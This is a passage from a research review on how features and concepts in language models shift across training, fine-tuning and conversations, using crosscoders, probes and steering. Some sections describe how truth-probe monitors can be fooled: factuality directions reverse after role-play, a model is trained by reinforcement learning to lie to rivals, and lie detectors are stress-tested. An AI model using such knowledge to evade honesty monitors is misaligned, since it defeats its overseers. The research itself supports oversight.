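Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause. The study therefore used the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training). The same approach gave checkpoints at 2, 4, 33 and 3,000 billion tokens for OLMo, and at 0.55, 6,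 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

For each set of two or three checkpoints, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens. They then labelled the features with the largest effects by reading the texts that activated them most. The table gives the relative indirect effects of some Pythia features.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
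| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", including in words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments mattered most at the early checkpoint, and features for whole grammatical classes mattered later. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off by then, so a steady test score is poor evidence that a model's concepts have stopped changing.

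About half of the "man" feature's total effect falls at 1 billion tokens, almost none at 4 billion, and nearly all the rest at 286 billion. These scores measure only the feature's effect on these tests, so they don't show that the concept disappeared and came back. At 4 billion tokens, the model may still have represented "man" while other features produced the same effect. The lengths of the feature's three directions would help to distinguish these possibilities. A length near zero at 4 billion would suggest that the concept was gone, while an ordinary length would mean that the model represented it but hardly used it for agreement. Features with this pattern were uncommon, and most responded to punctuation or apparently random tokens, which made them harder to interpret than "man".

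Several of BLOOM's early features worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb of a sentence only in English. Later features more often covered several languages, such as one for relative pronouns like "that" and "que". Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for grammatical agreement each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

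The labels involve judgement, and the selection favours features that affect grammatical agreement. The trend from fragments to classes is therefore well supported for grammar, but it may not hold for the kinds of concepts a goal would refer to.

### Two phases of pretraining

Ge and colleagues followed features at finer intervals, using 32 checkpoints each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Pythia trains on 2 million tokens per step, so these features began to form after about 2 billion tokens, during the period when its grammar scores jumped.

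The direction of a typical feature also changed sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to its earlier direction. It then turned more slowly, and the final direction was still recognisably similar to the one just after that change. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would fail afterwards, even for a concept the model had kept throughout.

Ge and colleagues compared the network's predictions with two simple statistics of the training text: how common each token is, and how often each token follows another. Before the features formed, while the loss was already falling fast, the predictions quickly came to match both statistics, and the loss approached the lowest value that these statistics alone allow. They call this the statistical phase, and the period after it the feature-learning phase.

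They also measured how much room each feature has in activation space. For feature *i* this is

*C*ᵢ = (*d*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has *C* = 1. Two features of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees have 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This fits a picture in which the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

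Once formed, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak (0.31 across 100 features that a language model rated for complexity). Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

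Features with known roles give clearer evidence of an order. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work, which found that induction depends on information about preceding tokens.

Evidence from both model sizes supports the two phases, but both models belong to the Pythia family and were trained in much the same way, so it is not known how closely the timing carries over to other models.

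### About fifty stable features

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints instead of using crosscoders. They matched features by when they were active rather than by direction. Two features could match if their strengths on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. A feature counted as persistent if it stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training.

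By this standard, Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features and Pythia-410M had 49. By step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text badly, 73% of the features in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were present. Their patterns of activity were already similar to the final ones, but their directions were not. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding that feature directions turn during training, and suggests that what a feature responds to can settle well before its direction does.

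A simple classifier could partly predict from a feature's activity at step 1,000 whether it would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, it ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. But across the whole population, only four of the 37 features it ranked highest persisted.

To test whether these features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 at once from Pythia-160M. The loss rose by 0.90, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57, and the two uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 without the persistent features and by 0.14 without the less persistent ones.

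Almost all of the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from removing 19 features without a clear meaning, many of which respond to encoding errors or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing the other 32 together, including features for recognisable things such as "However" at the start of a sentence, raised the loss by only 0.001. The persistent features that affect prediction most therefore do not look like concepts. Stecher and colleagues also describe a hierarchy that links 64% of the smaller model's active features to the persistent ones. But a link requires only overlapping contexts, and by their test just 0.4% of the links between persistent features resemble the relation between a kind and a subkind.

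The 51 features that survived make up about 2% of the active features in Pythia-160M, whereas most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed lasted. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. Separately trained dictionaries can lose a feature by chance. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries need a lot of data before their features become reproducible, but Stecher and colleagues trained each one for only 4,000 steps on batches of 64. A crosscoder may instead overstate how many features last, because its shared strengths favour those that do. The figure of 51 is therefore better understood as the number of features that survived this matching than as the size of the model's permanent ontology.

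Labels such as "persistent" also depend on the time scale. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) classes a feature as early-decaying if its direction reaches at least half of its maximum length in an early period, later shrinks by at least 30% of that maximum, and peaks fairly early. The paper uses a logarithmic time scale that spans the available checkpoints, so the early period ends at step 62 in Pythia and at step 3,197 in OLMo-2-7B. The label therefore refers to quite different stages of learning in the two models.

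### When a shared concept looks new

The same tools can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version often contains features whose direction in the base model has zero length. Researchers had taken these to be concepts that chat training introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of them exist in both models, and that the crosscoder's sparsity penalty had made them look specific to the chat model.

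In complete shrinkage, the penalty eliminates a weak but real direction. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty reduces a feature's contribution by *λ*/2, but here it does so separately in each model. With *λ* = 0.4, a contribution of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while one of length 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept too.

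The other error, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1 in both models adds 2*λ* to the penalty, and two separate features also add *λ* + *λ* = 2*λ*. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, the crosscoder may record the concept as a loss from the base model and a gain in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

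Their test for these errors, latent scaling, looks for the supposedly new feature in the base model. It finds the multiple *β* of the feature's chat direction that best explains each model's activations, and takes the ratio

*ν* = *β*(base) / *β*(chat).

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems has occurred. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B trained with the usual penalty, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

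Most of the apparently new features passed when the crosscoder used BatchTopK instead, which limits the number of active features and does not penalise length. A shared feature takes up one place and a split pair takes up two, so the limit favours sharing. The apparently new features also explained more of the chat model's behaviour. Adding the more chat-specific half of them to the base model's activations, then passing the result through the later layers of the chat model, closed about 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of a response. The less specific half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking features by length in this way did not identify the important ones.

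The surviving features include ones for questions about the model's own experiences, for false statements by the user, and for several reasons to refuse. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. But the crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct accounted for about as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed.

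Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. The difference matters for a goal that relies on the old concept, because that concept may now cover different cases.

Relative norms from different papers also may not be comparable, because the term has more than one definition. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger one, halve the result and add one half. Lengths of 0.2 and 0.6 then give 0.83 instead of 0.75. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, so a cutoff chosen for one doesn't suit the other.

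### Finding small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates the opposite problem, because a crosscoder may miss a change that is real. The change may alter activations only slightly and rarely, so a feature for it does little to reduce the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to the method. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that need not be shared, and gave these features their own smaller limit on how many can be active. They also added a term to the loss that rewards these features for predicting the difference between the two models' activations,

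‖*x*(tuned) − *x*(base) − Σ *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ(tuned) − *d*ᵢ(base))‖²,

where the sum leaves out the shared features. Finally, they included responses that each model had written to ordinary prompts, since the effects of fine-tuning should be concentrated there.

They tried this on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking temperatures or a secret word to hint at. The method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten, and the next best crosscoder did so in six. To check for false discoveries, they compared a model with an exact copy of itself. All the reserved features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

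That control is important because a design that reserves space for differences could easily produce them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) goes further and divides the dictionary into features exclusive to each model and features they share, which makes it possible to compare models with different architectures. In a comparison of a Qwen and a Llama model, it found a Qwen-only feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism. But the design itself makes these features exclusive, so a separate test, such as latent scaling, is needed to check whether the other model really lacks the concept.

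A feature that stands out after fine-tuning may not be new, either. When Kassem and colleagues pushed the base model's activations along the features they had found, the model often showed the trained behaviour too. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have made the model use a direction that already had much the same meaning.

### What reinforcement learning preserves

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good results without specifying the steps. To see how each method affects a model's features, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies each of the base models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data, one copy with each method.

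Both methods improved performance in mathematics, but their side effects differed. Qwen3-4B's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning but rose to 89.5% after reinforcement learning. In the crosscoders, most features had relative norms near 0.5 under either method, so the tuned models shared them with the base model. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with relative norms above 0.8 and some near 0, which suggests that the model both gained and lost features. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same pattern.

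These crosscoders used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features that look new are probably shared. But this error affects both training methods and would not obviously create the difference between them. The conclusion that reinforcement learning changed the dictionary less than the other method did is therefore more reliable than the number of new features.

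Shi, Han and colleagues also argue that the features specific to supervised fine-tuning settle early, while those specific to reinforcement learning keep changing. They compared the 50 most distinctive features at each of five checkpoints. The lists overlapped heavily for supervised fine-tuning, but hardly at all for reinforcement learning until near the end. This evidence is weaker because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features with the same number in separate crosscoders need not correspond. Also, if reinforcement learning makes hardly any feature distinctive, small errors could determine which 50 rank highest.

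They then looked for features that explain the improvement outside mathematics. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right, they found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active after reinforcement learning on every task. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learned models fail on 14–46% of the questions, and strengthening them in the base models led those models to answer 13–56% correctly.

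The selection of questions exaggerates these effects. The reinforcement-learned model had answered all of them correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. Guessing at random on questions with four options would correct about a quarter of the base model's mistakes. The larger gains are well above that, but some of the smaller ones are not. A comparison with the same number of random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features. The result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning makes more use of concepts the base model already has, but does not prove it.

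### Whether forgotten concepts are gone

A network that learns one task after another often gets worse at the earlier ones. It may have lost the concepts it needs for them, or its later layers may no longer use those concepts correctly. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in image classifiers. After a network had learned one task, they trained an autoencoder on its activations. They then trained the network on further tasks and ran images from the first task through it again. Many of the autoencoder's features were no longer active.

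To see whether these features had only moved, they fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones:

*h*(old) ≈ *W h*(new) + *b*.

They then fed the mapped activations to the same autoencoder. If a feature became active again, they called it recovered. If it did not, they used a probe to try to predict its former activity from the new activations, and called the feature lost only if the probe's F1 score was exactly zero.

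The map brought back many of the missing features, though the number depended on how the network had learned the later tasks. In one two-task experiment, almost no features were still missing after the map when the network had been trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps the network's outputs on the old task close to what they were. This method had also preserved performance best. On a two-task version of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task fell from 91.4% to 90.8% with this method, compared with a fall from 93.3% to 66.9% under ordinary training.

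No feature was lost by the strictest test, but a single correct positive prediction is enough to pass it, because that puts F1 above zero. The average scores are more informative, and under ordinary training they fell as the network learned more tasks, so some concepts did become harder to recover even with a new probe. As with any probe, successful recovery may also come partly from general information about the image that the network never needed to learn. Applying the same map to an untrained network would show how much.

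*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting through changes in the length and angle of a feature's direction. The direction can shorten or turn towards those of other features, and later layers may keep reading the old direction. Shortening matters when features overlap, as the quantity *C* from Pythia shows. Two features of equal length at 60 degrees each have *C* = 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its *C* falls to 0.5 because the other feature now interferes with it more. A feature perpendicular to all the others keeps *C* = 1 as it shrinks, and later layers can correct for the change by reading it more strongly.

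Their mathematical model, in which a network reads out known features, also predicts that forgetting will be worst when both tasks activate the same feature but need it for conflicting purposes. In the model, ordinary gradient descent does not change the direction of a feature that the new task does not activate.

Masip and colleagues then used a crosscoder to follow features in a small vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. The vectors for features important to old tasks became shorter, while their overlap with other features changed little. The researchers also built new classifiers that read these features along their current directions. This should have restored accuracy if the old classifiers had only been reading the wrong directions. It did so only for the first task, which suggests that fading features were the main cause of the lost accuracy.

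This seems to contradict the recoveries that Filus and colleagues report, but the two teams tested recovery differently. Filus and colleagues fitted their map freely to images from the old task, so it could amplify faint signals and combine information from the whole activation. Masip and colleagues used only five features per task, fixed their weights by original importance, and could not use features missing from the crosscoder. The networks also had different architectures. Together, the experiments suggest that much of a forgotten concept often remains in a weakened or displaced form. A researcher with old data and the original network may be able to recover it, but the changed network may no longer be able to use it.

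## Checking whether a concept keeps its meaning during a conversation

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but each activation depends on all the text so far. A concept could therefore shift within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for factuality, the difference between true and false answers, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Such a shift would undermine any monitor that uses a direction fitted on short prompts to detect false statements.

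### The margin score

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The Google DeepMind team had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "Yes" was factually correct as often as "No". Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. Each conversation also had questions on its own topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

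The team gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer. Logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions then gave a direction along which factual answers score higher. For each question, let *φ*⁺ be the score of the factual answer and *φ*⁻ the score of the other one. The margin is the total over all questions,

margin = Σ (*φ*⁺ − *φ*⁻).

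In an invented example with two questions, the factual answers score 2.0 and 1.0 before a conversation and the false ones score −1.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.0. After the conversation, the factual answers score −1.0 and 0.2 and the false ones score 1.5 and 0.7. The margin is now −2.5 − 0.5 = −3.0, because the false answers lie further towards the "factual" end than the factual answers do.

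The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. This is useful because Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that context with no bearing on a sentence's truth can still considerably change the sentence's position along such directions. But the subtraction also hides some errors. For example, if the two answers score −1 and −3, the margin is +2, although the regression classes both as false.

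### From opposite day to chakras

The team first fitted the direction on questions with no conversation before them. They then put a short conversation before held-out questions. The user announces that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The separation between factual and false answers weakened after the opposite-day request and reversed after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed both reversals with more noise.

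Such a direction might track only the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The team therefore refitted it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling answers by fact in both cases, so the new direction had to separate true from false even when the prompt reversed the model's answers.

Next, they replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative across the later layers of the network. Gemma's accuracy changed in much the same way.

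| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The labels for the consciousness questions are debatable, since under them a model's denial that it has experiences counts as factual. The chakra conversation is the better test because its answers are less ambiguous.

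The team saw a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, sending nearly the same user messages, so the effect did not depend on the replayed script. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The team also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin substantially back towards the facts, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also lowered the margin for generic questions, but accuracy on them stayed near 95%.

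Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations had. The team tested Gemma after exchanges in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a larger one.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it uses context less. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, since each conversation needs its own questions.

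### The same push at different turns

The direction fitted at the answer cannot show what causes the answer, because the model has already received the answer by that point. The team therefore fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No", and ran a steering experiment by pushing activations along it. This push made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to the chakra questions when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the chakra conversation.

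In the consciousness conversation, the push had similar effects before and after, so success in one long conversation does not guarantee success in another. The experiment also does not show whether Gemma uses the original factuality direction, because the direction it tested comes from a different token and has a different role.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the concept changed, so the model came to count different claims as true. Another is that the model took on a role, and the direction reflected what the character would claim. Or the direction may never have represented factuality, only something that usually accompanies it. A change in where the model stores factuality would not be enough to explain the result, because the old direction still worked for generic questions. But context does rotate truth directions, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that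 the change depends consistently on the layer.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. The two-sided argument is their best evidence, since a lasting change of belief should not reverse with every message. The weak effect of the stories also fits this explanation, though the stories differed from the conversations in more than their framing.

#### A direction that stands for something else

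*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe can measure the wrong thing. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those cases could be tracking either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that ranks a share *a* of pairs correctly by truth must rank 1 − *a* correctly by required answer.

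Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival in the test. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one class scores above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is complete reversal. A probe fitted on cases with allies scored 0.006 on cases with rivals. A probe fitted on both scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. However, the second probe may only have read a copy of the prompt retained in the activations, and it had about twice as many training examples.

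Refitting a probe can also make a concept appear to shift. Across 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted on each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Lampinen and colleagues kept their direction fixed throughout each conversation, so refitting did not cause the reversals they found.

Their opposite-day examples separate the factual answer from the requested one, but not from what the speaker believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. In the chakra conversation, the character's beliefs differ from the facts.

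von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this and other confusions. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so. In another, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" above "[11]" as the sum of 7 and 6. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually preferred the wrong answer in the right brackets.

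They then fitted a probe with extra examples in which the prompt demands a false "Yes" or "No" but the labels follow the facts. It scored at least 0.988 on all their tests of this kind, across three models. They also tested true and false answers that followed the same prompt, which told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored 0.900 on this test. An earlier probe scored 0.201, down from 0.982 when the true and false answers followed separate prompts.

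These results make the third explanation plausible for many published probes, but do not settle whether it applies to the chakra conversation, because the experiments cover only single exchanges. Lampinen and colleagues also included reversed answers when they refitted their direction, and it still flipped. Even the new probe scored only 0.693 when Gemma played a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed every test for known confusions but scored 0.171 on the characters, so other confusions probably remain.

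#### Role or belief

If the model has changed its beliefs, it should defend a claim when challenged and reason from it elsewhere. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined these tests with truth probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and scored false statements that each character would have accepted, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

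Prompts changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth representation. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended 14% of the claims when challenged. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims in the test and used 82% as premises in its reasoning.

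The small effect of prompted roles seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's message, but they got similar results with statements in the model's own reply, so placement doesn't seem to explain the conflict. It may come from the models, the topics, or the difference between giving a model a short description of a character and having it play one for many turns.

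Researchers could decide between these explanations by applying both kinds of test to the same long conversation. At each turn, they could compare the original direction with one fitted on examples where facts, instructions and the speaker's beliefs disagree. If only the original direction flipped, the third explanation would be right. If both flipped, they could end the role and then challenge the model's claims. A retraction would suggest that the model had been playing a role, while continued defence would suggest that the concept or the model's beliefs had changed. Existing evidence gives the least support to a lasting change, but even a temporary role is enough to make a monitor classify false statements as factual.

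### Concepts learned from examples in context

The model already had the concept of factuality before the conversation, but context can also give familiar words new relations to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" to the points of a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words produced by walking at random between neighbouring points. The model had to continue the walk, although the prompt never described the grid.

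They averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the plot came to look like the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. Identical activations for every word would give zero, so the team also checked that the words stayed distinct. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose sharply.

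When the words were the days of the week arranged in a scrambled circle, the model learned to follow the new order but also kept the old one. The two main directions still showed the usual order, and the new circle appeared in the third and fourth.

A model may not need a map to continue the walk. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that the model can copy a word that followed the current word earlier, because consecutive words are always neighbours. Disabling the attention heads that do this copying substantially reduced performance.

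Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a learned map work together. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words. Both shapes appeared in the activations, along separate directions. Moving an activation from one context into the other also transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the second context. But those pairs could have occurred in the first context, so copying there might explain the transfer. Normalised energy also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better map should have lowered it.

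A model may also make little use of a map that appears in a plot. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grids in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The models continued a walk well when it was in their own reply but poorly when it was in the user's message, although the activations showed the grid equally clearly in both cases. They also struggled to learn rules such as "move two steps down" from examples. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. In these tasks, the grid was mostly a candidate concept, because the models made little use of it.

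Stating the new relations outright has a stronger effect than giving examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the weekdays came in a scrambled order, then compared the distances between the models' activations for each day with the distances between days in the new and usual orders. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. Replacing one day's activation with another's made the model name the day after the second one in the new order, so the model was using this arrangement of activations. Smaller models often kept the usual order.

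Part of the disagreement with Park and colleagues comes from the teams reading activations at different tokens. David and Fomin read the activation at the end of the prompt, but found that the usual order still prevailed at the weekday token. A check for a shift in meaning therefore has to specify the token as well as the layer.

### Extraction methods that take account of time

Sparse autoencoders give each feature a fixed direction and encode every token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this assumes about language. If *R*(*f*ₜ) is the sparsity penalty on the feature strengths at token *t*, adding up the penalties amounts to assuming the probability

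*P*(*f*₁, …, *f*_T) ∝ exp(−*λR*(*f*₁)) × … × exp(−*λR*(*f*_T)).

A product of this kind implies that the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the expected number of active features stays the same throughout a text. Real activations fit neither assumption. The preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations vary in more dimensions as a text goes on.

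Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders, splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new. Only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders. The predictable part followed the events of a story, while ordinary autoencoder features mostly grouped tokens by wording. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part reflected the correct reading, while the ordinary features reflected the misleading one.

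This separates slowly changing context from new information, but a feature in the predictable part could still change meaning as a role develops, because that part uses one fixed dictionary. Researchers would have to test such features with the same questions at successive turns, as Lampinen and colleagues did for factuality.

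## Changing a concept inside a trained model

Training and context can change a model's concepts as a by-product. Researchers also change them on purpose, for example to stop a model from using a harmful concept or to correct what a category covers. They can alter activations while the model runs, build named concepts into the network, restrict what further training can use, or edit the weights directly.

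Whatever the method, an edit should change the intended behaviour and what follows from it, and leave unrelated behaviour the same. If the aim is to remove a concept, neither a new probe nor brief retraining should easily recover it.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering, the operation that changed discs on Othello-GPT's board, adds a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*,

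where *v* has length 1. Ablation, or projecting a direction out, subtracts whatever the activation has along *v*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*.

Suppose the activation is *x* = (2, 1) and the concept's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the concept present is *x* · *v* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with *α* = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the amount to 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which lowers it to 0.

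If a second concept lies along (1, 0), steering raises its amount from 2 to 3.8 and ablation lowers it from 2 to 0.8, although nobody meant to change it. Directions overlap in superposition, so side effects like this are hard to avoid. Neither operation changes the weights, so the effects end when the researcher stops applying it.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, steered a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They compared it with the base model using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Multiplying the strength of one reserved feature by 32 raised the share of responses that called a tool listed in the prompt by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48–82, on 40 prompts). With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest gain was 70 points and required 33 features,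 though two of its features gave a gain of 57.5 points.

The feature responds to the formatting around tool calls, and the score does not measure whether a call is appropriate. In the published example, the prompt lists seven tools but contains no clear request. The model normally outputs a request for more details, but when steered it makes up a user who wants to split a list of numbers and calls a tool to do it. This counts as a success. The experiment therefore shows control over the tendency to call tools, as Shportko and colleagues also describe it.

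The word "localizing" in the title is also too strong. Passing the tuned model's activations through a crosscoder and back, with no steering, raised the score by 31 points on average across 48 crosscoders. The same treatment let the base model name a correct tool in 6.8% of cases, up from none, so the reserved features did not contain everything relevant to tool use. As a control, the experimenters steered features reserved for the base model, which by design cannot affect the tuned model. A random push of the same size might also have increased tool calls.

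### A layer of named concepts

Instead of searching for a direction afterwards, a designer can build a set of named ones into the network. In Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, the first part of the model encodes the name or description of each concept as a vector *c*ᵢ of length 1. The new layer turns an activation *l* into a list of concept scores,

(*c*₁ · *l*, …, *c*ₙ · *l*),

and then turns the scores back into an activation with a pseudo-inverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the first step. Anything the concepts cannot express is lost, so the later layers need a short period of training to adapt. A user can then turn a concept down by reducing its score.

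Bidusa and Markovitch chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories and added the layer to a small sentence encoder with 384 entries per activation. Accuracy at telling positive from negative Yelp reviews stayed at about 90.8%. When they turned down "Economy", the classifier marked as positive some reviews complaining about prices that it had previously marked negative.

The evidence for this control is a few examples, with no count of how many other reviews changed. The names also need checking, because a high score means only that an activation resembles the encoded name. The concepts for Yelp include "Potato museums", "Entertainment in Chennai" and "Trade", and "Trade" might still carry information about prices after a user turns "Economy" down.

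### Blocking a direction during training

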